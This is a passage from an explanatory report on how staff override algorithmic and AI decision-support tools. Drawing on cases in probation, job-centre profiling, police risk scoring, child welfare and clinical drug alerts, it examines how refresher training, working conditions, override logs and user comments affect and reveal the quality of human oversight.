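The office with the least booster training reported the fewest departures from the tool and had the lowest test score. This does not show that boosters make officers override the tool more. The three Pennsylvania offices differed from one another despite having the same schedule, and the one that stands out had only four officers in this part of the study. The researchers considered the offices too small to compare statistically. The gaps between the two Louisiana offices could easily be due to chance, even the larger one, which was in lenient recommendations.

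The two states also used different tools. Pennsylvania's Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory produces a score that determines the risk level. In Louisiana, officers using the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth weigh the items and set the level themselves. Officers who follow that level are partly agreeing with their own judgement, which may be why departures were rarer in the second Louisiana office. The ratings did not show whether the departures were right in either state.

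The knowledge scores are equally hard to interpret. First-year officers scored 63% on average, the same as their more experienced colleagues. Boosters may have added nothing to what officers learned in the first course, or they may have kept experienced officers' scores from falling.

*Sustainability of Evidence-Based Practices*, a journal article on the same reforms, lists continued training and monitoring among the things essential to sustaining the practice. That is plausible, but other things differed besides training. In Pennsylvania, supervisors regularly reviewed completed assessments, and one office made the quality of assessments part of each officer's performance evaluation. Another office had new leadership and raised the share of young people it assessed from 37% to 96%.

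In their 2018 bulletin, Vincent, Sullivan and colleagues recommend regular boosters, the first within six months of the initial course. In the University of Massachusetts studies they draw on, every office received a booster after about six months, so there was no other interval to compare. They also describe a survey of staff in three states who used the Ohio Youth Assessment System, of whom 95% had received formal training but only 40% had received any follow-up. When 282 of them scored a written case, 53% matched the benchmark, and most of the others were within a point of it. Vincent, Sullivan and colleagues suggest that staff turnover and the passage of time may have weakened the effect of the initial training, but they do not compare the scores of staff with and without follow-up.

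Even good evidence that boosters increase overriding would not count in their favour, because overrides may make predictions less accurate. McCafferty, in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, used statewide data from Ohio and found that a tool's original risk levels predicted reoffending better than the levels after professionals had adjusted them. Some of those adjustments may have been better than they look, because a young person moved to a higher level may receive closer supervision and so not reoffend.

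### Refreshers in other fields

Research on overriding lacks a randomised comparison of training intervals, but research on resuscitation training has one. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned nurses to practise chest compressions and ventilation every one, three, six or 12 months. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed excellent resuscitation, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of the three-, six- and 12-month groups. The monthly figure comes from only 26 people, compared with 46 to 48 in each of the other groups, and those who kept up a monthly schedule may have been unusually committed.

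The trial suggests that a rarely used skill can fade within months and that short, frequent practice can slow the loss. It does not show how often decision-support training should be repeated, because resuscitation is largely a physical skill with a fixed standard, and better technique carries no risk comparable to a user wrongly overriding the AI.

Airport screening resembles supervising a reliable model, because screeners look for something that is almost never there. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they found it. Screeners therefore see more threats than real luggage contains, and get feedback on each inserted one.

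*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) suggests why retraining may help. In laboratory experiments, people missed more targets when targets were rare, mainly because they became more reluctant to report them rather than less able to tell them from harmless objects. Brief retraining with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting targets when they became rare again.

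A hospital could use similar bursts of practice to counter the effect of long runs of correct outputs. But the benefit in this research came from a change in threshold, which in decision support would also increase detrimental overrides. The bursts therefore suit staff who over-rely on a model, but could harm those who already dismiss too many of its alerts. The practice would have to use separate cases, because planting false alerts in live patient records would be dangerous.

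Repeating workplace phishing training can achieve little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Employees who had recently taken the yearly security course were no less likely to fall for the messages. Training shown immediately after someone clicked a bad link lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Three quarters of users spent a minute or less on the training page.

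Employees can ignore AI training. In *Beyond Training*, Sahni and Chilton (2025) interviewed ten experienced users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Nine thought formal training would be useful, but seven had ignored the introductory videos they received, for reasons including lack of time. Most learned by trial and error or from colleagues. A sample of ten people recruited through professional networks cannot show how common it is to ignore training, but a deployer should record who completed a refresher, not just who received the link.

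The phishing experiment counted only how often people fell for bad messages, which corresponds to following wrong outputs. It did not count how often they ignored genuine messages, which corresponds to overriding correct outputs, so a course could have scored well even if it frightened employees into doing this.

### Why a survey could not settle the question

Asking hospitals how often they train staff, and staff how often they override the AI, would be much cheaper than running an experiment, but it would be hard to tell whether training caused any difference in overriding. If nurses with quarterly training overrode more than nurses with yearly training, the training might be the cause. But hospitals that train more often may also be better run, with enough staff to check alerts and managers who support a nurse who disagrees with the system.

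A poor model could also lead to both more training and more overriding. If users override 30% of wrong outputs (h) and 2% of correct ones (f), they override 4.8% of all outputs when the model is right 90% of the time and 7.6% when it is right 80% of the time. If the hospital with the weaker model responds to its errors by training quarterly, the survey will show its nurses training more and overriding about 58% more often, even if their ability and habits are the same as those of nurses elsewhere.

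Self-reports are also hard to interpret because answers can depend on how the question is asked. In the two Louisiana probation offices, only about 40% of officers mentioned the tool or the needs it covers when interviewers asked an open question about what guided their recommendations for services. When asked to rate how well they targeted the needs the tool had identified, officers in the same offices gave themselves 5.8 and 6.5 out of 7. They may have followed the tool without thinking to mention it, or the direct question may have led them to give the answer they thought they should.

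Some surveys measure intentions rather than behaviour. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital in early 2025 about how strongly they intended to override alerts. Alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with that intention. Because the nurses were surveyed only once, the study cannot establish whether the fatigue or the intention came first, and a nurse who intends to override may not do so when a patient's alert appears.

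Using system logs would avoid relying on memory but would not account for differences between hospitals. A more convincing study would follow the same wards while their training schedule changed at randomly chosen dates, and record whether each AI output was right.

### Calendar dates or events

Forgetting and habituation develop without any visible event, so retraining on fixed dates is a reasonable way to counter them. Fixed dates work poorly for model updates and staff turnover. If an update can arrive at any time between yearly courses, staff work with outdated lessons for six months on average. With quarterly courses, the average is six weeks. New employees who have to wait for the next course face the same delay.

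| Occasion for training | Problem it addresses | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Forgetting, habituation | Can come long after a change, and may repeat what staff still know |
| New member of staff | Turnover | Does nothing for existing staff |
| Model update | Lessons that no longer apply | Depends on notice from the provider and a comparison of the two versions |
| Shift in overrides | Possible habituation, fatigue or drift | Several causes can produce the same shift |
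| Incident | A specific error that staff missed | One memorable case can make staff too suspicious |

Training for an update has to come before the new version goes live, and it can be short if it concentrates on where the model now makes errors. A minor update that doesn't change where errors occur may need only a notice. If overrides shift, the cause should be investigated before staff are retrained. If staff override less because the model has improved, a refresher about its old errors could undo the benefit.

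Trainers can use an incident as a real example while people still remember it. But in the spacecraft experiments by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust never fully recovered after an early wrong diagnosis, so a session about one patient the tool missed should also include ordinary cases in which the tool was right.

A sensible schedule would therefore train new staff before they use the tool, retrain everyone before any update that changes where the tool makes errors, and add a short refresher at fixed intervals to cover what people forget without noticing. No trial has tested this combination. Six months is a defensible starting interval for the refresher, but only because it matches the probation advice and the deployer has to start somewhere.

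The deployer can then measure the fading directly by testing staff on a fresh set of right and wrong outputs immediately after the course and again just before the refresher. It can assign refresher dates at random, so that some people wait three months and others six or nine. If the group's h was 0.30 before training, 0.50 just after it and 0.37 six months later, about a third of the gain is left, which implies a time constant of roughly six months. Recording f on the same tests shows whether staff can still tell wrong outputs from right ones or are only more suspicious of all outputs.

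## How working conditions shape overriding

Staff who pass every test of their training may still override a system almost never, or nearly every time, at work. Counsellors in Polish job centres changed 0.58% of the results of an algorithm that sorted unemployed people, while doctors in one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of warnings about harmful drug interactions. The counsellors had to justify every change in writing, during interviews that lasted about five minutes, and many of the doctors' warnings were probably irrelevant to the patient, so the difference doesn't show that the doctors were more independent.

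### Polish job centres

Poland introduced a tool for profiling unemployed people in 2014 and has since abandoned it. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers. The software then assigned the person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third of people were given the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

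Counsellors were allowed to change the profile. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite labour ministry figures showing that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, although they changed very few profiles overall. The software required a written reason and displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question.

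The ministry's handbook told counsellors when to override a profile, but its advice was more about dishonest clients than algorithm errors. Counsellors could change a profile if they sensed that a person's attitude did not match their answers. The ministry also refused to disclose how the scoring worked until a court ruled against it in 2016.

The low rate doesn't show that staff were satisfied with the tool. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres said in the government's evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work. Some counsellors influenced the result without using the override button. The questionnaire had no option for homelessness as an obstacle to finding work, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills instead. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.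 *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022) concludes that these hidden workarounds, together with policy and the way offices were run, help explain why staff who were critical of the algorithm rarely corrected it openly.

The official rate therefore understates how often counsellors departed from the tool, and nobody has shown whether their changes were right. "Employment potential" has no clear outcome to check a profile against. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace discrepancies between the algorithm and the law it was meant to apply, so a profile could be legally wrong even if it predicted a person's job prospects well. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, adds professional norms and the technology itself to the list of influences, but the case it covers is no more current.

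### The Home Office tool

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration decisions or enforcement. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that targets and backlogs make it tempting to approve recommendations without looking closely.

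The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and that there are no targets for either. Even without targets, officials may have too many cases to examine each one. Staff have training materials and reference manuals, but no figure for how often they reject recommendations appears to be public, and there is no public check of whether their rejections are right. Privacy International complained to the regulator about the tool in August 2025.

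The Home Office's justification rule also seems to be the wrong way round, because it makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting one. Training materials mention recommendations about deportation and bail conditions, and wrongly accepting one of these could do a migrant serious harm.

### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. The score guides how much protection she gets. Police are trained to overrule the system when the evidence warrants it, but they reportedly keep its score about 95% of the time.

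That figure dates back to at least 2014. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa del sistema VioGén* (2022), an outside audit, takes it from a study published that year by Zurita Bayona, while The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, attributes it to officials. VioGén-2 replaced the original system in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect in July 2025, with training sessions for police units, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). No override rate for the new version appears to have been published.

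Officers were sometimes wrong to keep low scores. About 14% of women whom the system placed at low risk reported further harm, as did 8% of those at negligible risk. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had been scored as low or negligible risk. These figures do not measure the share of errors that officers should have caught, because a low score still allows for some risk and the review covered only women who had been killed, not the many others with the same scores.

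Overriding could also make things worse. In a case that del Pozo Pérez (2023) recounts, officers lowered a woman's risk rating from the algorithm's "low" to "not appreciated" without further inquiries, although AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes the override as a power to raise the score. In September 2020 a Spanish court found against the Interior Ministry for failing to protect the woman adequately. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model removes the lowest level, "not appreciated".

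### When a child-welfare tool showed wrong scores

The best evidence that staff can correct a deployed system comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. If the tool predicts a top-band risk that a child will be removed from home, it marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

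For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the tool displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding reports the county had to investigate by law.

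Workers overrode 34% of all the tool's flags for mandatory investigation, and 43% of the flags it had raised by mistake. They could therefore tell wrong flags from correct ones to some extent, even though every override needed approval.

They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose real score was higher and around 30% of the rest. After investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others in that range. This suggests that many of the overrides led the county to families who needed help.

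A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the model's recalculated score, which can itself be wrong about the child. Some scores also differed because information about the family changed after the call. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the workers would look better at spotting underestimates than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

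The study gives several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could hear the details of the call, and they had the original records and time to inspect them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which later recruits will not have done. The county did not vary any of these conditions, so the study cannot show which mattered.

### Drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of such alerts. Overall, reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians working from guidelines, judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interactions alone, the share ranged from 0% to 95%.

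Many alerts are poor. In a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions between 2019 and 2021, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Almost half of the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners. The software raised false alerts because it looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored patient details such as heart-rhythm measurements. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, which suggests that most overrides were harmless.

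Overrides were more worrying in the primary care practices that *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined. These practices had screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, but prescribers still overrode 60% of those that remained. Reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so it may not represent their colleagues. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that examined harm found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

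Doctors who override a drug alert and prescribe the drug anyway may still intend to take the precaution the alert recommends. In the Saudi hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), doctors gave "will monitor as recommended" as the reason for 33% of overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for another 27%. Some may not have followed through, because choosing a stock reason is also a quick way to close a warning.

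### Why the rates differ

Most of these figures are old, and they are not directly comparable because a profile covers every client, while an alert appears only when the software detects a possible problem. Even so, they show how differently people treat output under different conditions.

| System | Known preparation of users | What overriding required | Override rate | Were the overrides right? |
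|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Ministry handbook | Written reason and a logged change | 0.58% | Unknown |
| VioGén | Training to overrule scores | Unclear | About 5% | Unknown overall, at least one harmful |
| Home Office tool | Manuals and training materials | Explanation | Not public | Unknown |
| Allegheny's mandatory flags | Experience of deciding without a score | Supervisor's approval | 34% | More common when the flag was wrong |
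| Drug alerts | Unclear | Often a short reason | 46% to 96% | Between 29% and 100% judged appropriate |

Part of the contrast comes from false alerts. More overrides are justified where false alerts are more common, as in the two invented wards. The rest of the contrast depends on effort and on whom the organisation blames for a mistake.

Suppose a user thinks that an output is wrong with probability q. Following a wrong output brings the user blame B₁, and overriding a right one brings blame B₂. Following takes effort E₁, and overriding takes effort E₂. A user who wanted only to keep their own costs down would override when

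qB₁ + E₁ > (1 − q)B₂ + E₂,

which means when

q > (B₂ + E₂ − E₁) / (B₁ + B₂).

The values below are invented, with blame and effort on the same scale.

| Working conditions | B₁ | B₂ | E₁ | E₂ | Doubt needed before overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame and effort | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Only an override needs a written reason | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Both choices need a written reason | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
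| A mistaken override brings three times the blame | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Dismissing an alert is easier than changing a prescription | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30% |

A Polish counsellor who suspected that a profile was wrong, but was less than 80% sure, might reasonably have accepted it. A doctor might dismiss an alert that was more likely right than wrong, because following it meant finding another drug. If the extra effort of overriding is greater than B₁, the user's benefit from overriding a wrong output, the user never overrides, even when certain that the output is wrong. This applies to a judge who can pass responsibility on to a risk score, because B₁ is then close to zero.

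People do not calculate like this, but the model shows why training may fail to change behaviour. A course can help a counsellor recognise a wrong profile without making it any easier to correct. Rule changes affect how sure a counsellor must be that a profile is wrong before overriding it, but they don't help the counsellor tell wrong profiles from right ones.

### What an override rate can and cannot reveal

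A very low override rate limits how many of a system's errors users can have corrected. Counsellors using the Polish algorithm changed 0.58% of profiles, so they could have corrected at most 5.8% of its errors if it was right in 90% of cases, but all of them if it was right in 99.5%. A rate near zero could therefore result from careless approval or excellent judgement, depending on how accurate the system is.

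High override rates are just as ambiguous. If 20% of alerts are correct and doctors override 90% of all alerts, they must be dismissing at least half of the correct ones. If only 5% are correct, doctors could override 90% of all alerts without dismissing any correct ones.

Poly and colleagues' review includes two studies of alerts about kidney function. In one, intensive care staff overrode 97.1% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. In the other, prescribers treating outpatients overrode 78.2%, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. A manager who looked only at override rates would have intervened in intensive care, although it had about 12 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, compared with 55 among outpatients.

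These studies examined only the alerts that clinicians overrode, so they did not count how often clinicians followed incorrect alerts.

### What has to accompany training

Before introducing a tool, an organisation can estimate how much time staff will need to check its alerts. Ward A, the invented example from earlier, has 135 alerts per 1,000 patients. If each takes ten minutes to check, the ward needs 22.5 hours of staff time, and without those hours some alerts will not be checked properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, but none of the deployed cases compared staff who had more time with staff who had less.

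**Access to the underlying information.** Users need to see the records behind a score as well as the score itself. Allegheny's workers could find the family history that the faulty queries had missed. This is good evidence that access makes correction possible, but the county had no comparison group of workers without access. New staff will never have worked without the tool, so organisations also need to teach them to read those records.

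Requiring staff to give a reason whether they follow or override the AI removes the bias towards the choice that needs no explanation. However, if staff follow half the outputs, this doubles the paperwork compared with requiring reasons only for overrides, and people can fill the box with a stock phrase. An unequal rule can be sensible when one kind of error is worse than the other. Allegheny, for example, asks for approval to close a high-risk case because missing a child in danger may be much worse than an unnecessary visit. Where there is no such reason, equal justification is a good default, though it does not appear to have been tested against a one-sided rule in a deployed system.

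Staff also need protection when they override in good faith and turn out to be wrong, though they should remain responsible for the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people answerable to others reduced automation bias. The Polish rules, however, singled out those who changed a result. A fair policy would judge both overriding and accepting a result by whether the user had looked at the relevant evidence. It would protect a nurse who examined a patient and recorded why she dismissed an alert, but not the Spanish officers who lowered a score without further inquiries. No trial of such protection seems to exist.

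### The case for limiting discretion

These conditions make overriding easier, which helps only if people override well. American judges' use of risk scores gives reason to doubt that they do. Courts introduced the scores to advise judges on whom to release before trial, and supporters expected far fewer people to be jailed. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that later studies found either no effect or a much smaller one than expected, largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed the scores.

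Such variation can also be unfair. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Albright found that the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where human errors had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but followed ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

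These findings provide stronger evidence about inconsistency than about accuracy. The Ohio youth-justice data mentioned earlier address accuracy more directly, since professionals' adjustments made risk levels less predictive.

In Allegheny, giving workers a score while leaving them room to disagree did not have the same effects. Workers still investigated about 45% of cases, but their choices matched the score more closely. The share of investigations that led to a new case or joined an existing one rose from 37% to 44%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the tool widened racial gaps, or that workers followed its highest-risk assessments less often in richer neighbourhoods.

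An organisation could therefore limit discretion only where a mistaken override would do most harm. One way is to require a second person's approval. In Allegheny, the need for a supervisor's approval may have stopped some bad overrides, but it may also have discouraged good ones. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar cases with and without the approval rule.

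## What overrides and comments can tell those responsible for a model

A call worker who rejects a mistaken flag corrects one case, but the faulty query behind it will keep producing mistaken flags until someone traces and repairs it. The people who can repair it, in the deployer's IT department or at the provider, were not there when the worker doubted the flag. They depend on what the worker leaves behind, which may be a log entry, a reason picked from a list, a comment, a rating or an incident report. A formal feedback channel has to get this information to them.

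### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Override log | When, where and how often users depart from the model | Whether they were right, or which wrong outputs they followed |
| Reason code | Common reasons, in a form that is easy to count | Reasons missing from the list, or whether users meant the one they chose |
| Free-text comment | A particular fault and where to look for it | How common the fault is |
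| Rating | Which outputs pleased or annoyed the users who rated them | Whether an output was correct, or what other users thought |
| Incident report | How an error led to harm, or nearly did | How often that happens, or errors nobody noticed |

Override logs require no extra work from users, but they can group together very different decisions. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which users overrode 742 of the 1,243 times it fired. In 650 of those overrides (nearly 88%), users explained that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They were postponing the decision, so these overrides do not show whether the alert was right.

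Override reasons are useful only if users enter them with care. In the two hospitals covered by *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, users gave no reason for 37.7% of about 4.2 million overridden alerts. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which does not explain why the alert was overridden. They typed a reason for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh", leaving about one usable comment per thousand overrides.

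Badly designed lists of override reasons are partly to blame. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected reasons from ten American sites and found some that had nothing to do with drug interactions. Other reasons left the matter to a colleague, who often could not see the entry. A deployer that wants to learn about its model needs a short list that separates "the output is wrong" from "the output is right but does not suit this patient" and "I will act on it later".

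Comments are rare but specific. In *When Nudges Don't Budge*, a study of alerts that encouraged doctors to stop certain drugs, doctors commented on 779 of 67,412 alerts, or 1.15%. The most common theme, in 308 comments, was disagreement with the guideline behind the alerts. Those doctors objected to the recommendation itself, so no software repair would have satisfied them.

Ratings of language models are sparse too. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports a hospital pilot in which users rated 47 of 815 answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. Because the rest were unrated, the share that users would have approved could be anywhere from 3% to 97%. The reasons users gave were more useful than the ratings. They complained most often about omissions and reported only one hallucination, so a hospital could start by testing for omissions.

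Users can't override or comment on an alert that fails to appear, so these signals miss such failures. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found this kind of failure particularly difficult to detect. A deployer can find it through incident reports or by checking the records of patients for whom no alert appeared.

### Faults found in irritated comments

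*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) is the best demonstration of what comments can reveal. It tested whether furious override comments could reveal faults systematically. The study began after a student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, was reading through overrides and happened to notice that some doctors sounded furious.

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 alert rules fired at least once, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. Sixty-two rules counted as broken because they had fired at least once against their own stated logic. Another 13 needed improvement because they ignored important information in the chart. Together, these 75 rules made up more than a quarter of all the rules in use.

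One rule warned about patients on the heart drug digoxin whose potassium was low or had not been measured for 90 days. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed", meaning a damaged sample, where the rule expected a number. Doctors commented that the patient's potassium was normal. After the rule was repaired, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended beta blockers to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed it under a different class.

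Aaron and colleagues also compared three ways of deciding which rules to examine first.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with irritated words or punctuation | 16 |
| Share of comments that a trained text classifier marked as worth investigating | 17 |
| Random order | About 12 |

The way users commented helped identify faulty rules, but the number of comments did not. The classifier found only one more faulty rule than the word list and required someone to label a sample of comments first, so the hospital group dropped it. Reading every comment was feasible because the 120 rules drew about 55 a day, averaging 25 characters each. The team responsible for the alerts now gets a daily email of all new comments, with the irritated ones highlighted.

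The count of faulty rules is a minimum, because the researchers did not examine rules with fewer than ten comments. Users also had other ways to report faults. Aaron and colleagues mention an earlier collection of 68 alert faults, which were most often discovered through a user's report to a help desk, a safety-reporting system or the maintenance staff, while comments uncovered five.

*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville that asked clinicians to help improve the hospital's alerts. It ran two rounds in 2020. The hospital had 419 alerts that fired about 488,000 times a week, and users accepted 1.5% of them. Volunteers each chose one or more alerts, studied the logic, history and acceptance data, and read the override comments. The programme also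 advised them to write personally to the people who saw the alert most often, because individual messages brought more useful answers than a survey. The volunteers then checked the clinical evidence, agreed on a change with those it affected, tested it and measured the result.

The 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, turned off ten and left 32 as they were. Weekly firings fell by about 71,000, or 15%, but more than half of the drop came from turning off a single unnecessary alert. Some participants spent two hours on the work and others 20 or more. McCoy and colleagues counted firings and clicks, not patient outcomes, so the programme's effect on care is unknown.

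Both projects dealt with fixed rules, as does the more recent *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. In one of its examples, a suicide-risk alert fired because of an old diagnosis, such as depression, on the patient's problem list instead of the reason for admission. The language-model pilot collected ratings and comments, but no published study appears to have used override comments to find faults in a deployed machine-learning model and then confirmed those faults.

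The method would carry over only in part. A rule that fires against its own logic is broken, but a risk model may raise a false alert while working as its developers expected. Judging a model requires its error rate, which comments cannot supply. Comments could still help find faulty inputs. A model that receives "hemolyzed" instead of a number could also produce a wrong score, and a doctor who knows the patient's potassium could spot the error in the same way.

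### From a signal to a decision

A deployer's records of how a tool was used limit what it can learn later. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, propose logging whether the patient was eligible for the tool, whether the tool was working, what the user saw and when, what the user did, and which version of the model produced the output. They have not tested the framework, and two of them work for a company that develops diagnostic software, but recording each of these items prevents a specific mistake.

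The number of outputs users saw is the denominator for every rate. Forty overrides out of 500 outputs is a rate of 8%, but if a display fault hid half the outputs, staff overrode 16% of those they saw. The model version matters because an update can create new errors, which a log that mixes two versions will hide.

Next, the deployer should split the figures by site, role and type of case. If ten wards each receive 50 outputs, and nine wards override 4% of them while the tenth overrides 44%, the overall rate is only 8%. Kirchhoff and colleagues also suggest comparing senior and junior staff. If specialists override most alerts and junior doctors accept most of them, the alerts may not be specific enough, the junior doctors may need training, or both. Rates in small groups vary a lot by chance, so the deployer should use these splits only to decide where to look first.

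Someone with the right expertise then has to review a random sample of outputs, including ones that users followed, because reviewing only the overrides would miss any error that everyone accepted.

If the review finds a problem, the date it began is a good clue to its cause. Wright, Hickman and colleagues list causes such as changes to codes and data fields, software upgrades, rules that someone disabled or edited by accident, and faults in connected systems. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. A learned model can also drift without any such event, and users can start to behave differently because of new colleagues, a heavier workload or one bad experience.

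| What the review finds | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| The model is as accurate as before, but users reject more right outputs | Find out why they lost trust, then retrain them |
| Many false alerts have scores just above the threshold | Consider a higher threshold |
| An input is missing, late or miscoded | Repair the data |
| The errors fall mainly in one site or group of patients | Restrict use there |
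| The errors are dangerous, and no quick repair exists | Suspend or withdraw the model |

Changing the threshold trades false alerts against missed cases. Suppose a higher threshold in ward A, the invented ward with 95 false and 40 correct alerts, would remove 40 false alerts and five correct ones. The change would be worthwhile only if a missed case is less than eight times as bad as a false alert, which is doubtful for sepsis.

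Withdrawing a system is easier if the deployer has prepared for it. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much deterioration is too much, who may suspend the system and how staff will work without it. They regard withdrawal as a normal safety measure rather than a sign of failed innovation.

The last step is to tell users what happened to their reports. A nurse who never hears back may reasonably conclude that nobody reads her comments, but deployers and providers can easily neglect this step. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a survey of ChatGPT users in which only 11.2% of the 152 people who had sent written feedback received any follow-up from OpenAI. Most of those who did were satisfied with it.

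### An alarm worked through

Suppose staff usually override 8% of a model's 500 outputs a week, or 40. Even if nothing changes, the weekly rate will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) = 0.0121,

or about 1.2 percentage points. A common convention in quality control is to investigate when a figure lies more than three standard deviations from its usual level. The upper limit is then

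0.08 + 3 × 0.0121 = 0.116,

which is 11.6%, or about 58 overrides. The lower limit is 4.4%, or about 22. It is worth watching too, because a sudden fall may mean that staff have stopped checking.

If each override were independent of the others, chance alone would push the count above the upper limit in about one week in 500. A hospital with 20 such charts would get about two false alarms a year. In practice it would get more, since decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

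In one week, staff override 63 outputs. The table shows three changes that would produce this number. It assumes that the model is usually right in 90% of cases and that users usually catch half of its errors.

| What changed | Corrective overrides | Detrimental overrides | All overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a usual week) | 25 | 15 | 40 | 460 |
| The model's accuracy fell to 80% | 50 | 13 | 63 | 437 |
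| Users became more suspicious | 25 | 38 | 63 | 437 |
| Users learned to catch almost every error | 48 | 15 | 63 | 483 |

The alarm would be the same in all three weeks, even though users were doing better than ever in one of them. Crossing the limit is therefore a reason to investigate. A manager who took it as proof that the model had failed might withdraw a good model just as staff had learned to use it well.

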